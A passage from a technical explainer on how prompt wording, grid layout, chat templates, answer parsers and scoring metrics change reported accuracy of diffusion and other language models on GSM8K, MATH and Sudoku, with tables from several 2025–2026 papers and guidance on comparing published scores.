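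Minor changes to a prompt had smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues took the first prompt in the table and changed only its opening, for example with a stray quotation mark, a dollar sign or the word "please". With one token per step, the best and worst of the eight versions differed by 1.07 points, or 14 of the 1,319 problems. The difference grew to 3.18 points with two tokens per step and 3.79 with four.

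Zhang and colleagues attribute this growth to conflicts between tokens the model chooses at the same time. The best version can also change with the decoding settings. The version that began "let's" scored slightly above average with one token per step, but lowest of the eight with both two and four.

### When a new template changes the ranking

If a new template raised or lowered every score equally, comparisons between decoding methods would still hold. To test whether they do, Zhang and colleagues ranked seven methods on each of six GSM8K templates. One was LLaDA's standard method, which fills one position per step, and the others were designed to be faster.

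They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if both templates put the same method ahead and discordant if they disagree. For n methods,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Seven methods make 21 pairs. If 16 pairs have the same order under two templates and five have the opposite order, tau is (16 − 5)/21, or 0.52.

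The average over all pairs of templates was 0.539, so switching templates reversed about five of the 21 comparisons. For LLaDA-1.5, a later version of the model, the average was 0.495.

Two of the six templates contain solved examples, so these averages mix the effects of wording and examples. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the four templates without examples have an average tau of 0.63, which still means about four of 21 pairs are reversed.

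Tau doesn't measure the size of each difference, and some of these reversals are between nearly tied methods. Elastic-Cache, one of the faster methods, beat the standard method by 0.46 points on one template and lost to it by 0.76 on another. When Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over these six templates and two more for MATH-500, the standard method beat all six faster ones, though the closest was 0.08 points behind. A researcher who tests a new method on a single template can easily report a gain that other templates wouldn't show.

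### How many solved examples to include

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of solved examples in a GSM8K prompt. These are the accuracies of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Decoding method | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one token per step | 71.72 | 76.04 | 76.72 | 76.35 | 75.44 |
| Fast-dLLM | 70.51 | 73.77 | 76.04 | 75.74 | 76.35 |
| AdaBlock-dLLM | 71.95 | 74.60 | 75.82 | 75.74 | 76.12 |
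| AdaBlock-Fast | 71.27 | 74.22 | 75.28 | 75.66 | 75.59 |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | 70.28 | 70.74 | 72.56 | 72.78 | 72.10 |
| Elastic-Cache | 72.18 | 75.97 | 76.12 | 75.97 | 76.65 |
| WINO | 70.74 | 73.31 | 74.75 | 74.45 | 75.13 |

For every method except dKV-Cache-Decode, the first example helped more than any later one. The number of examples also affects which method looks best. With two examples, the standard method beat all six alternatives, but with four examples it lost to four of them. It lost by at most 1.2 points, or 16 problems, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

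The prompt without examples contained only the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer". Solved examples may have helped mainly by showing that the reply should include working. With a different zero-shot template, which put just "Q:" before the problem, the standard method scored 77.33 percent, higher than its score with any number of examples in the table. The gain of about five points from examples therefore depends on which zero-shot prompt is used for comparison.

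The 70.28 percent score for dKV-Cache-Decode without examples should be read with some caution, because the paper's comparison of templates reports 66.94 percent for what appears to be the same prompt.

### Laying out a Sudoku grid

The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokeniser, may merge neighbouring digits. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), which is about solving grid puzzles, notes that standard tokenisers join some groups of two or three digits into one token. Suppose a tokeniser takes digits three at a time. The puzzle 1240300020140100 from the d1 prompt then becomes

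```
124 | 030 | 002 | 014 | 010 | 0
```

When a 4×4 Sudoku is written as one unbroken string and the tokenizer groups digits in threes, the first cell of row 1 falls at the start of a token, the first cell of row 2 in the middle, and the first cell of row 3 at the end. The model must recover the digits in each token before it can compare the cells of a column. If each row is on its own line, every row splits the same way, into three digits and then one. Spaces or commas between the digits usually keep the cells in separate tokens.

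Layout also changes the distance in tokens between a cell and the one below it. If every digit, space and line break is one token, that distance in a 9×9 puzzle is nine in a single string, ten in a grid of lines, and 18 in a grid with spaces between digits. In all three layouts, the distance is the same throughout the grid, so a model can learn to use it. If the tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, the distance can vary.

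Researchers who train small models for Sudoku can choose the tokens. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) uses one token for each character of an 81-digit string, and *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) adds a separator between rows. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also gives the model each cell's row, column and box. An evaluator of a finished model can change only the layout, but can print the tokens to check whether any cells have merged into one token.

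*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) compared three layouts of 9×9 Sudoku on general language models: a line of 81 digits, a grid of nine lines, and triplets giving the row, column and value of each cell (141 puts a 1 in row 1, column 4). No model solved a puzzle in any layout, so the table shows the percentage of correct cells.

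| Model | Puzzles | One line | Grid | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 46.39 | 44.62 | 27.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 | 34.9 | 31.70 | 44.45 |
| o3-mini | 10 | 29.38 | 30.99 | 29.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 22.22 | 20.00 | 25.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 39.26 | 41.48 | 31.85 |

These percentages overstate the models' performance because the clues seem to count as correct cells. Every score in the last three rows corresponds to a whole number of cells out of 810, the total for ten boards including the clues. The puzzle that Giannoulis and colleagues print has 24 clues, so copying them without solving anything would score about 30 percent.

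Ten puzzles are also too few to compare layouts. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 41.48 percent with the grid to 31.85 percent with triplets, a difference of 78 cells, which is less than one full board.

The results from 1,000 puzzles are firmer, but they differ by model. Compared with the grid, triplets lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 points and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 13. The triplet prompt also required the answer in triplets, while the other two prompts required a line of 81 digits, so the effect could come from how the models read the puzzle or how they wrote the answer. Putting the rows on separate lines didn't help either model.

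### Newer evidence on layout

Newer models show large layout effects on other grid puzzles. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) gave three reasoning models 150 puzzles of each of six kinds, both as plain text characters and as comma-separated integers. In Bridges, for example, the solver connects numbered islands, and in Undead, the solver places monsters so that the right number are visible from each edge of a grid with mirrors. The table shows accuracy with plain characters and then with integers, rounded to whole percentages.

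| Puzzle | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 74 → 91 | 69 → 81 | 58 → 95 |
| Galaxies | 1 → 29 | 19 → 35 | 5 → 37 |
| Flow Free | 29 → 34 | 30 → 38 | 43 → 51 |
| Loopy | 9 → 16 | 11 → 23 | 6 → 13 |
| Undead | 44 → 18 | 73 → 65 | 29 → 23 |
| Pattern | 53 → 44 | 75 → 53 | 66 → 69 |

On Bridges, Gemini 3 Flash went from last place to first when the layout changed. With 150 puzzles, the standard error of each score is at most about four points, so chance could explain the smaller changes but not the largest.

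Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to tokenisation. In the plain text version, tokens often contained parts of two neighbouring cells, and rows of equal length had different numbers of tokens. The integer version's tokens lined up with the grid much better. But alignment can't be the only effect of the change, because accuracy on Undead fell for all three models. Replacing symbols with numbers may make some puzzles harder to interpret, and the best layout may differ between puzzles.

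Changes to the instructions helped far less. Maniparambil and colleagues tried 11 conditions on DeepSeek V3.2, including worked examples, advice to plan ahead and demonstrations of recovering from mistakes. None significantly improved its accuracy on the hardest Bridges puzzles, and most lowered it.

*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) found that removing the spaces between characters improved accuracy on one grid task but reduced it on a word search, where the tokeniser joined the letters into small groups. Writing each cell of the word search as row, column and value did not significantly improve accuracy.

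None of these experiments measures how much layout contributed to Dream's low score in the d1 setting. An evaluator could measure this by giving Dream the short prompt with the puzzle as a string, while keeping the answer as a grid and the generation length at 24 tokens.

### Chat templates

Developers usually train chat models on text formatted with a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Evaluation software may apply the template automatically, so two evaluators can write the same question and still send the model different text.

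*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on MATH-500 with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The R1 template in the table includes an instruction to give reasoning and an answer in separate tags.

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
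| R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained these models on questions followed directly by answers. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer a question when the prompt used a suitable template. Whether a template helps therefore depends on the base model.

An unsuitable template can also exaggerate the gains from later training, as the d1 format may have done for Dream. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only for its answer format improved its MATH-500 accuracy by about 29 percent. Accuracy rose as the model put more answers in the required box, but on some benchmarks it kept rising after the number of boxed answers levelled off.

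The effect also occurs outside the Qwen2.5-Math models. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the chat template to an otherwise identical prompt lowered accuracy for all six models tested, including Qwen3-8B. That test used 200 mathematics questions per model and one solved example, so it doesn't show that chat templates lower accuracy in general.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

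Concern about prompt format grew after *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that differed only in details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between equivalent formats. Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points.

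Changing the format also changed how models ranked. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14 percent chance of leading by at least two points in another format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which no format was best overall. GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

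Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt templates comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared the usual scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Switching to the language-model judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to 0.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings on different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

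Part of that change may be due to the models doing a different task, rather than to stricter or looser marking. The usual method for the multiple-choice tests compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the models never wrote an answer. To use the judge, Hua and colleagues needed the models to write one.

MATH provides a cleaner comparison because the models wrote answers under both methods. The ranking correlation was 0.96 with a program that recognised equivalent expressions, the same as with the judge, so good rule-based scoring was enough to make the rankings stable.

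*Darmok* (2026) supports Hua and colleagues' argument with results on crossword clues. Removing guidance from the prompt or reordering the parts of the reply did not significantly change accuracy when formatting errors were counted separately from wrong answers.

Average accuracy can stay stable across templates even when results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On MATH, 32 percent of these questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

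The layout results from Maniparambil and colleagues hold up well against the objection about scoring, because their program repaired badly formatted replies and accepted any solution that followed the puzzle's rules. Zhang and colleagues' results also largely hold up, because their scorer compared mathematical values instead of exact text, but truncation could still explain part of the ten-point gap.

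Sclar and colleagues' results are more open to doubt because they mainly compared option probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Some of the Qwen2.5-Math gap probably also comes from answer format. Dream scored 8.5 percent in the d1 setting, and someone would have to read its replies to see how many contained a correct grid in the wrong form.

### Choosing templates and reporting the spread

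Sclar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both recommend testing several templates and reporting all the results. A practical procedure for Sudoku is:

1. Use practice puzzles to choose the layout, the solved examples and whether to apply the chat template. Check the tokens and read some replies.
2. Write five to ten templates that differ only in wording. Name one as the main template.
3. Save the list before running any test puzzles, and don't drop a template because its score is low.
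4. Run every model on every template with the same puzzles, length and decoding settings.
5. Publish the templates and all the scores, with the mean, standard deviation, lowest and highest.

The templates should all request the same kind of response. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five prompt variants for its reasoning questions. Four ask for or imply a short answer, while the fifth asks for step-by-step reasoning and allows 256 tokens. Including both kinds helps find weaknesses, but the spread in accuracy then also reflects the difference between direct answers and written reasoning. Results for different puzzle layouts should also be reported separately, because averaging over a string and a grid would hide any difference between them.

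For the eight GSM8K wordings at one token per step, the reported result would be "73.6 percent on average over eight templates, standard deviation 3.5, range 68.2 to 78.5". The standard error from sampling 1,319 problems is about 1.2 points, so accuracy varied more with the wording than it would with a different sample of problems.

Reports should state how many templates were tried, because the range of scores tends to grow with the number of templates. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations with two templates, 2.3 with five and 2.8 with eight.

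An evaluator comparing two models or methods should look at the difference between their scores on each template. On the six GSM8K templates, Elastic-Cache's score minus the standard method's was −0.23, −0.76, +0.46, −0.38, +1.90 and −0.53 points, an average of less than 0.1. An evaluator who used only the fifth template would have reported an improvement of almost two points.

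## Choosing the puzzles, reading the answer and scoring it

A Sudoku accuracy of 60 percent can mean that a model solved 60 percent of easy 4×4 puzzles, solved 60 percent of very hard 9×9 puzzles, or filled in 60 percent of the blank cells correctly. Changing only the puzzles can move a score from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero.

Dream scored 98.1 percent on 4×4 puzzles when it had to give only the answer. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Dream-7B a hundred 9×9 puzzles, also with an instruction to output only the finished grid, and it solved nine. They wanted the answer as a nested list, so grid size wasn't the only difference between the two tests. If every digit, comma and bracket is one token, that list takes 181 tokens, nearly ten times as many as a 4×4 grid.

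Dream went from solving 9 of the 100 puzzles to solving 80 after ten training passes over only 50 other puzzles. Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model, started at 0 and reached 15 after ten passes and 55 after fifty. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion architecture suits Sudoku better. But training on finished grids also teaches a model how to lay one out, and they don't report how many of Dream's 91 failures before training were badly laid out. Two much larger models did well without Sudoku training. LLaDA-flash, a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters, solved 78 puzzles, and the autoregressive Qwen3-80B-next solved 63.

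### Clue counts and puzzle collections

A 9×9 Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10²¹ solved grids, compared with 288 for the 4×4 version. Among puzzles of the same size, the number of clues greatly affects accuracy. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* trained small models, with 25 to 29 million parameters, only on 9×9 puzzles with 30 clues, and tested them on 2,000 puzzles at each of six clue counts. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Simplax is the paper's own method, MDLM fills in masked positions as LLaDA does, and UDLM starts from random tokens instead of masks.

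| Model | 40 clues | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplax | 98.4 | 90.5 | 61.7 | 24.7 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| UDLM | 97.0 | 84.2 | 48.7 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| MDLM | 98.1 | 85.8 | 47.1 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Autoregressive | 16.4 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The clue count also affects the ranking. MDLM scored higher than UDLM at 40 and 35 clues but lower at 30 and below. The three diffusion models were within 1.4 points of each other at 40 clues, and all scored below 1 percent at 17, so they differ clearly only at the counts in between.

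Part of the drop in accuracy from 25 clues to 20 may come from a change in the source of the puzzles. A program generated the puzzles with 25 or more clues. The 17-clue puzzles came from an existing collection, and the researchers added three clues to each of these to make the 20-clue set. Seventeen is the smallest number of clues that can leave a 9×9 puzzle with a single solution.

Two puzzles with the same number of clues can differ greatly in difficulty. The best-known collection on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, has a million puzzles, most of them fairly easy. Sudoku-Extreme, which appeared in 2025 with a small solver called HRM, has 422,786 test puzzles that require long chains of deduction. Sudoku-Bench, from the company Sakana AI, consists mainly of hand-made variants with extra rules, so a model must also understand rules it may not have seen before.

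Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, examined 256 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, which had 45 to 64 blanks each and about 25 clues on average. They note that puzzles with the same number of blanks placed at random are much easier. The one puzzle that Zhong and colleagues print has 40 clues. If it is typical, their 78 percent score for LLaDA-flash is weak evidence of how that model would do on Sudoku-Extreme.

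### Per-cell and exact-match accuracy

Exact-match accuracy is the share of puzzles whose whole solution is correct. Per-cell accuracy is the share of blank cells filled correctly, averaged over puzzles. If a model gets each blank right with probability q, independently of the others, then for a puzzle with b blanks

exact match = qᵇ.

The table gives the exact-match accuracy, in percent, that this formula predicts for a 4×4 puzzle with 8 blanks and for 9×9 puzzles with 41 and 56 blanks.

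| Per-cell accuracy | 8 blanks | 41 blanks | 56 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 66 | 12 | 6 |
| 99% | 92 | 66 | 57 |

Real errors are not independent. A model that swaps two digits in a row gets both cells wrong, so errors tend to cluster, and more puzzles come out entirely right than the formula predicts. If every puzzle has b blanks, exact match must lie in this range:

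1 − b(1 − q) ≤ exact match ≤ q.

For a given per-cell accuracy, the share of puzzles solved is lowest when every failed puzzle has just one wrong cell and highest when every failed puzzle has all its blanks wrong. If each puzzle has eight blanks, a model that fills 90 percent of the blanks correctly could have solved anywhere from 20 to 90 percent of the puzzles.

Random guessing also scores very differently on the two measures. Filling a 4×4 puzzle with random digits gets 25 percent of the blanks right on average, but solves a puzzle with eight blanks only once in 65,536 tries. On a 9×9 grid, the per-cell figure is 11 percent.

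A program that uses only the row rule does much better per cell. In the d1 puzzle 1240300020140100, two rows have one blank each and the other two have three. If the program fills each row with its missing digits in random order, it always gets the single blanks right and averages one correct digit in each of the other rows. It therefore averages four of eight blanks, or 50 percent per cell, but solves the whole puzzle only once in 36 tries on average.

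### Scores below chance

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search in Generation Order*, developed Order-Token Search, a decoding method that keeps several partial responses and drops the less probable ones. It improved results in mathematics and programming but made little difference on 4×4 Sudoku. With standard decoding, LLaDA scored between 5.5 and 11.7 percent, which they label average per-cell accuracy. No method they tried on LLaDA or LLaDA-1.5 scored above 17.7 percent, and they note that random filling would give 25 percent.

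Shen and colleagues suggest that the models haven't learned the constraints of Sudoku well enough for a search to help. But a model that wrote random digits in the right format would score 25 percent, so not knowing the rules can't by itself explain a lower score. Many of the answers were probably missing or malformed.

The chance baseline of 25 percent gives a rough estimate of how many answers were unreadable. If the readable answers were at least as accurate as random filling, their share was at most the score divided by that baseline, or 47 percent at a generation length of 128 and 22 percent at 512. The share could be higher if LLaDA chose wrong digits systematically, for example by repeating the digit to the left of each blank, which is never right. A count of unreadable answers would settle the question, but Shen and colleagues don't give one.

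Zhao and colleagues report almost the same scores as Shen and colleagues for LLaDA in the d1 setting, and call them simply "accuracy". The scores differ only at 256 tokens, where Zhao and colleagues report 6.7 percent and Shen and colleagues 6.5 percent. All nine of LLaDA's scores for GSM8K, MATH-500 and Countdown at these lengths are identical in the two papers, so they very likely used the same evaluation.

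The d1 setting probably uses per-cell accuracy for Sudoku, because many of the reported scores don't match a whole number of solved puzzles. Zhao and colleagues used 256 puzzles. Solving 17 would give 6.6 percent and solving 18 would give 7.0 percent, so no whole number of puzzles gives 6.7 percent. Eight of their twelve Sudoku scores don't match a whole number of puzzles, while all twelve of their Countdown scores do. None of Ou and colleagues' six Sudoku scores for untrained Dream and LLaDA in the d1 setting matches a whole number of puzzles out of 256 either.

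The metric in the Dream setting is less certain. The scores of 98.1 percent before training and 96.0 percent after diffu-GRPO also fail the check, but that test may have used a different number of puzzles. Under either metric, Dream solved most of them. If 98.1 percent is a per-cell score and every puzzle had nine blanks, like the one in the prompt, Dream solved at least 83 percent of the puzzles. In the d1 setting it solved at most 8.5 percent on average, since exact match can't exceed per-cell accuracy. The share of puzzles solved would then differ by at least 74 points between the two settings.

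The metric matters more for scores in the middle of the range. After ESPO training, Dream scored 71.8 percent in the d1 setting. If that is the share of cells filled correctly, Dream may have solved a much smaller share of the puzzles. With eight blanks per puzzle and independent errors, it would have solved only 7 percent. By the same calculation, LLaDA, which scored 86.0 percent, would have solved 30 percent. Training clearly improved both models, but the published averages don't show that either could usually solve a puzzle.

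### Finding the answer in the response

A response may contain reasoning, a copy of the puzzle and several attempts at a solution, so a program called a parser picks out the part to score. It usually searches for a pattern, such as text between two tags, then removes spaces and line breaks and compares the rest with the solution. A strict parser accepts an answer only in the requested form. A lenient one tries several patterns or takes the last thing that looks like an answer.

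Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Diffusion Language Models via Structured Suffix Modeling*, report both strict and lenient scores for mathematics problems. In the evaluation software commonly used for GSM8K, the strict parser looks for a fixed marker before the answer, and the lenient one takes the last number in the response. These are the scores with standard decoding, in percent.

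| Model and benchmark | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.39 | 37.38 |
| LLaDA-Instruct, MATH | 33.66 | 8.42 |
| Dream-Base, GSM8K | 76.27 | 75.74 |
| Dream-Base, MATH | 34.32 | 37.76 |

On GSM8K, LLaDA was slightly ahead of Dream with lenient parsing and 38 points behind with strict parsing. Lenient parsing can also lower a score, as it did for Dream on MATH. Dream filled nearly all 256 available positions, so it may have kept writing after the answer.

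The choice of parser can also create an apparent improvement. Cheng and colleagues speed up decoding by dropping from the model's input most of the masked positions after the current block. With their method and parallel decoding, LLaDA's strict GSM8K score rose from 37.38 to 76.95 percent, while its lenient score rose only from 78.39 to 79.38. The faster method mostly changed how LLaDA presented its answers, but a reader who saw only the strict scores might think its mathematical ability had doubled.

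Zhong and colleagues warn that their strict answer matching can give a model lower scores than its developers reported. They recommend using their scores to compare models within their study.

The same problem can arise with a Sudoku grid. Suppose the d1 prompt asks for the solution of 1240300020140100 as a 16-digit string between answer tags, and a model replies:

```
1243
3421
2314
4132
I filled 8 blanks.
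```

The grid is correct, but its score depends on the parser.

| Parser | Blanks counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a 16-digit string between the tags | No answer found | 0% |
| Looks for four lines of four digits | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Takes the last 16 digits of the response | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |

The third parser includes the 8 from the closing sentence and drops the first digit of the grid. This shifts the remaining digits by one cell, so a correct solution scores below chance.

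An evaluator also has to decide how to check the extracted answer. If a puzzle has only one solution, comparing the answer with that solution is enough. A program that checks only the rows, columns and boxes would accept a valid grid in which the model had changed a clue. Davis and colleagues found a few answers from current models that changed a clue or were valid grids other than the solution.

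If a problem has several solutions, checking answers against only one of them can mark correct answers wrong. Davis and colleagues retrained the small solver HRM on mazes that can have millions of equally short paths. It scored 84.6 percent when any shortest path counted and 16.7 percent when the path had to match the one in the dataset. A Sudoku generator that doesn't check for a unique solution creates the same risk.

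Counting malformed answers separately can show whether formatting explains a low score. Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles to answer with an 81-digit string. At the end of training, it solved none of 256 test puzzles, and 55 percent of its answers were not a single string of 81 digits. Formatting alone does not explain this result, because the model also solved none at an earlier point in training, when only 0.6 percent of its answers were malformed.

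### Frontier models on hard 9×9 puzzles

In October 2026, Davis and colleagues gave three frontier models the first 50 puzzles of their Sudoku-Extreme test set. The prompt showed the puzzle as nine lines of digits and asked for only the completed grid. It included no solved example. The models could still reason before answering. They ran at a high effort setting, with up to 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle. An answer had to match the solution exactly, and a response that hit a limit or ended in a provider error counted as unsolved.

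| Model | Solved | No answer | Mean output tokens | Mean cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 (68%) | 6 provider errors | 28,336 | $1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 (54%) | 14 at the token limit | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 (44%) | 11 provider errors | 18,797 | $0.19 |

The order of the top two models is uncertain because both left some puzzles unanswered. If Claude had solved all 14 puzzles on which it ran out of tokens, it would have scored 82 percent. If Astra had solved the six that ended in errors, it would have scored 80 percent. The 14-point gap between their actual scores could also be due to chance, because with 50 puzzles each score has a standard error of about 7 points.

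These puzzles required far more text than the 4×4 tests allow. On the 36 puzzles where Claude stayed under the limit, it used about 32,000 tokens on average. The final grid takes about 89 tokens, so nearly all of the output was reasoning, even though the prompt asked for only the grid.

Davis and colleagues do not mention any access to code or other tools. A model that could run code could write a short search program to solve any 9×9 Sudoku, and the test would measure programming instead.

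In their earlier test, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved none of 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Davis and colleagues don't state the token or time limits for April, so part of the rise since then may come from the test conditions. The April models also solved none of 200 Snowflake Sudokus, a variant made of joined hexagons, even though some of those puzzles had extra clues. In October, the newer models solved 96 to 100 percent of a harder set of Snowflake puzzles, using only a few thousand tokens each. A uniform zero on the easier puzzles could mean that the April models were much weaker, but a low token limit or a parser that rejected their answers would produce the same score.

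### Small specialised solvers

Several research groups have trained small neural networks only to solve puzzles. HRM (Hierarchical Reasoning Model) and TRM (Tiny Recursive Model) run the same layers many times to refine an answer. They output a digit for every cell without writing any reasoning. Davis and colleagues compared both models with their own solver, the Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT), on Sudoku-Extreme.

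| Solver | Parameters | Solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| TRM | 5 million | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Sotaku v2 | 0.8 million | 98.96% | 1.04% |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 5 million | 99.8% | – |
| LDT, up to 1,000 search rounds | 0.8 million | 99.988% | 0.0003% |
| LDT, up to 10,000 search rounds | 0.8 million | 99.999% | 0.0003% |

The scores come from different kinds of test. Davis and colleagues ran the released HRM model, used another group's reproduction of TRM, and took the Equilibrium Reasoners score from that method's own paper. Sotaku v2 trained on 2.7 million puzzles, while the others trained on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, such as rotated grids.

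LDT also has a limit on its search, which affects its score much as a token limit affects a language model's. It keeps a list of possible digits for each cell and removes those it predicts are impossible. When it gets stuck, it guesses, and when it detects a contradiction, it restarts from the original puzzle. It runs many attempts in parallel and gives no answer if it reaches the round limit without a solution. After one round, 75 percent of puzzles were still unsolved. Because LDT can return no answer, its accuracy and its share of wrong answers don't add up to 100 percent, so a reader needs both figures.

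Decoding, the procedure for generating an answer, also affects the accuracy of small solvers. In *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling*, Miele and Bogunovic (2026) tested a small diffusion model on 2,000 hard Sudokus with four decoding procedures. Accuracy varied by 25 points, even though the kind of noise used in training was the same and each answer took about 180 runs of the network.

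LDT, which scored 99.999 percent, was trained on Sudoku, while Astra, which scored 68 percent, is a general model that had only a prompt. The Qwen3.5-0.8B experiment is a fairer comparison, since that model also trained on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. It solved none, while LDT solved 96.5 percent even without altered copies of the puzzles in its training data. But Qwen had to answer directly, with at most 128 tokens for an 81-digit string, while LDT could search for up to 1,000 rounds. A language model trained to write out its reasoning and given tens of thousands of tokens might do much better.

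## Comparing published scores and reporting new ones

Two published scores for what seems to be the same model may differ because the models were different, because the tests were different, or by chance. A reader can narrow down the cause by checking the papers in this order:

1. **Model version.** Check whether each model is a base or Instruct version and what further training it had. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained one LLaDA by reinforcement learning alone and another on written solutions first. The two scored 37.1 and 42.2 percent on Countdown at 512 tokens, and readers may call either one "d1".
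2. **Puzzles.** Compare their size, number of blanks and source.
3. **Metric and parser.** If the responses are public, anyone can score them again at almost no cost. Verma scored a single saved set of GSM8K responses with three extraction programs and got 54.59, 87.87 and 90.37 percent.
4. **Prompt.** Compare the wording, solved examples, layout and chat template.
5. **Length.** Look for the limit or preset size, and for the share of responses without an answer.
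6. **Decoding.** Compare the temperature, the effort setting and, for a diffusion model, the number of steps and the order of filling.
7. **Checkpoint selection.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Find out which one the researchers reported and which puzzles they used to choose it.

If all seven match, the remaining explanations are software, hardware and chance.

### How one paper re-tested its rivals

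Wang and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method, SPG, with several earlier ones. SPG raises a lower bound on the probability of good responses and reduces an upper bound on the probability of bad ones. They also retrained LLaDA with diffu-GRPO and wd1, using the official code, and reported their results beside the published ones. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent at 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

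| Method | GSM8K | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO, published | 72.6, 79.8, 81.9 | 33.2, 31.3, 37.1 | – |
| diffu-GRPO, re-run | 72.2, 80.6, 81.3 | 30.9, 30.9, 34.4 | 7.2, 32.5, 29.3 |
| wd1, published | –, 80.8, 82.3 | –, 51.2, 46.1 | – |
| wd1, re-run | 74.6, 81.5, 83.0 | 48.8, 52.3, 50.8 | 33.1, 32.1, 22.5 |

Zhao and colleagues published Sudoku scores of 18.4, 12.9 and 11.0 percent for diffu-GRPO, but Wang and colleagues left the cells for those scores blank because their own test used new puzzles and three solved examples.

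Filling in the blanks would have been misleading. At 256 tokens, the better version of SPG scored 94.0 percent, 81.1 points above the published diffu-GRPO score. The re-run splits that gap into two parts:

94.0 − 12.9 = (94.0 − 32.5) + (32.5 − 12.9) = 61.5 + 19.6.

Only the 61.5 points compare the methods under the same conditions. At 128 tokens, the change of conditions works the other way:

82.9 − 18.4 = (82.9 − 7.2) + (7.2 − 18.4) = 75.7 − 11.2.

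So no fixed correction could convert the old Sudoku scores into new ones. The second part also includes a change in training, because Wang and colleagues used the three examples in both training and testing.

On GSM8K and Countdown, the re-run scores are within 2.7 points of the published ones for diffu-GRPO and within 4.7 for wd1. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to checkpoint selection, but scores also differed for the untrained model, which required no checkpoint selection. Both groups tested that model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on the same 256 Countdown questions, with the same generation lengths and number of steps. Zhao and colleagues got 20.7, 19.5 and 16.0 percent, while Wang and colleagues got 18.8, 16.8 and 16.8. The largest difference is 2.7 points, or seven questions, so differences of that size can evidently arise even when the model and the stated protocol are the same.

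The result of a re-run also depends on the code used. UniGRPO, another competing method, had no public code and had been developed on models that handle images as well as text. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version, so a low UniGRPO score could reflect the method or their implementation of it.

### Choosing a checkpoint

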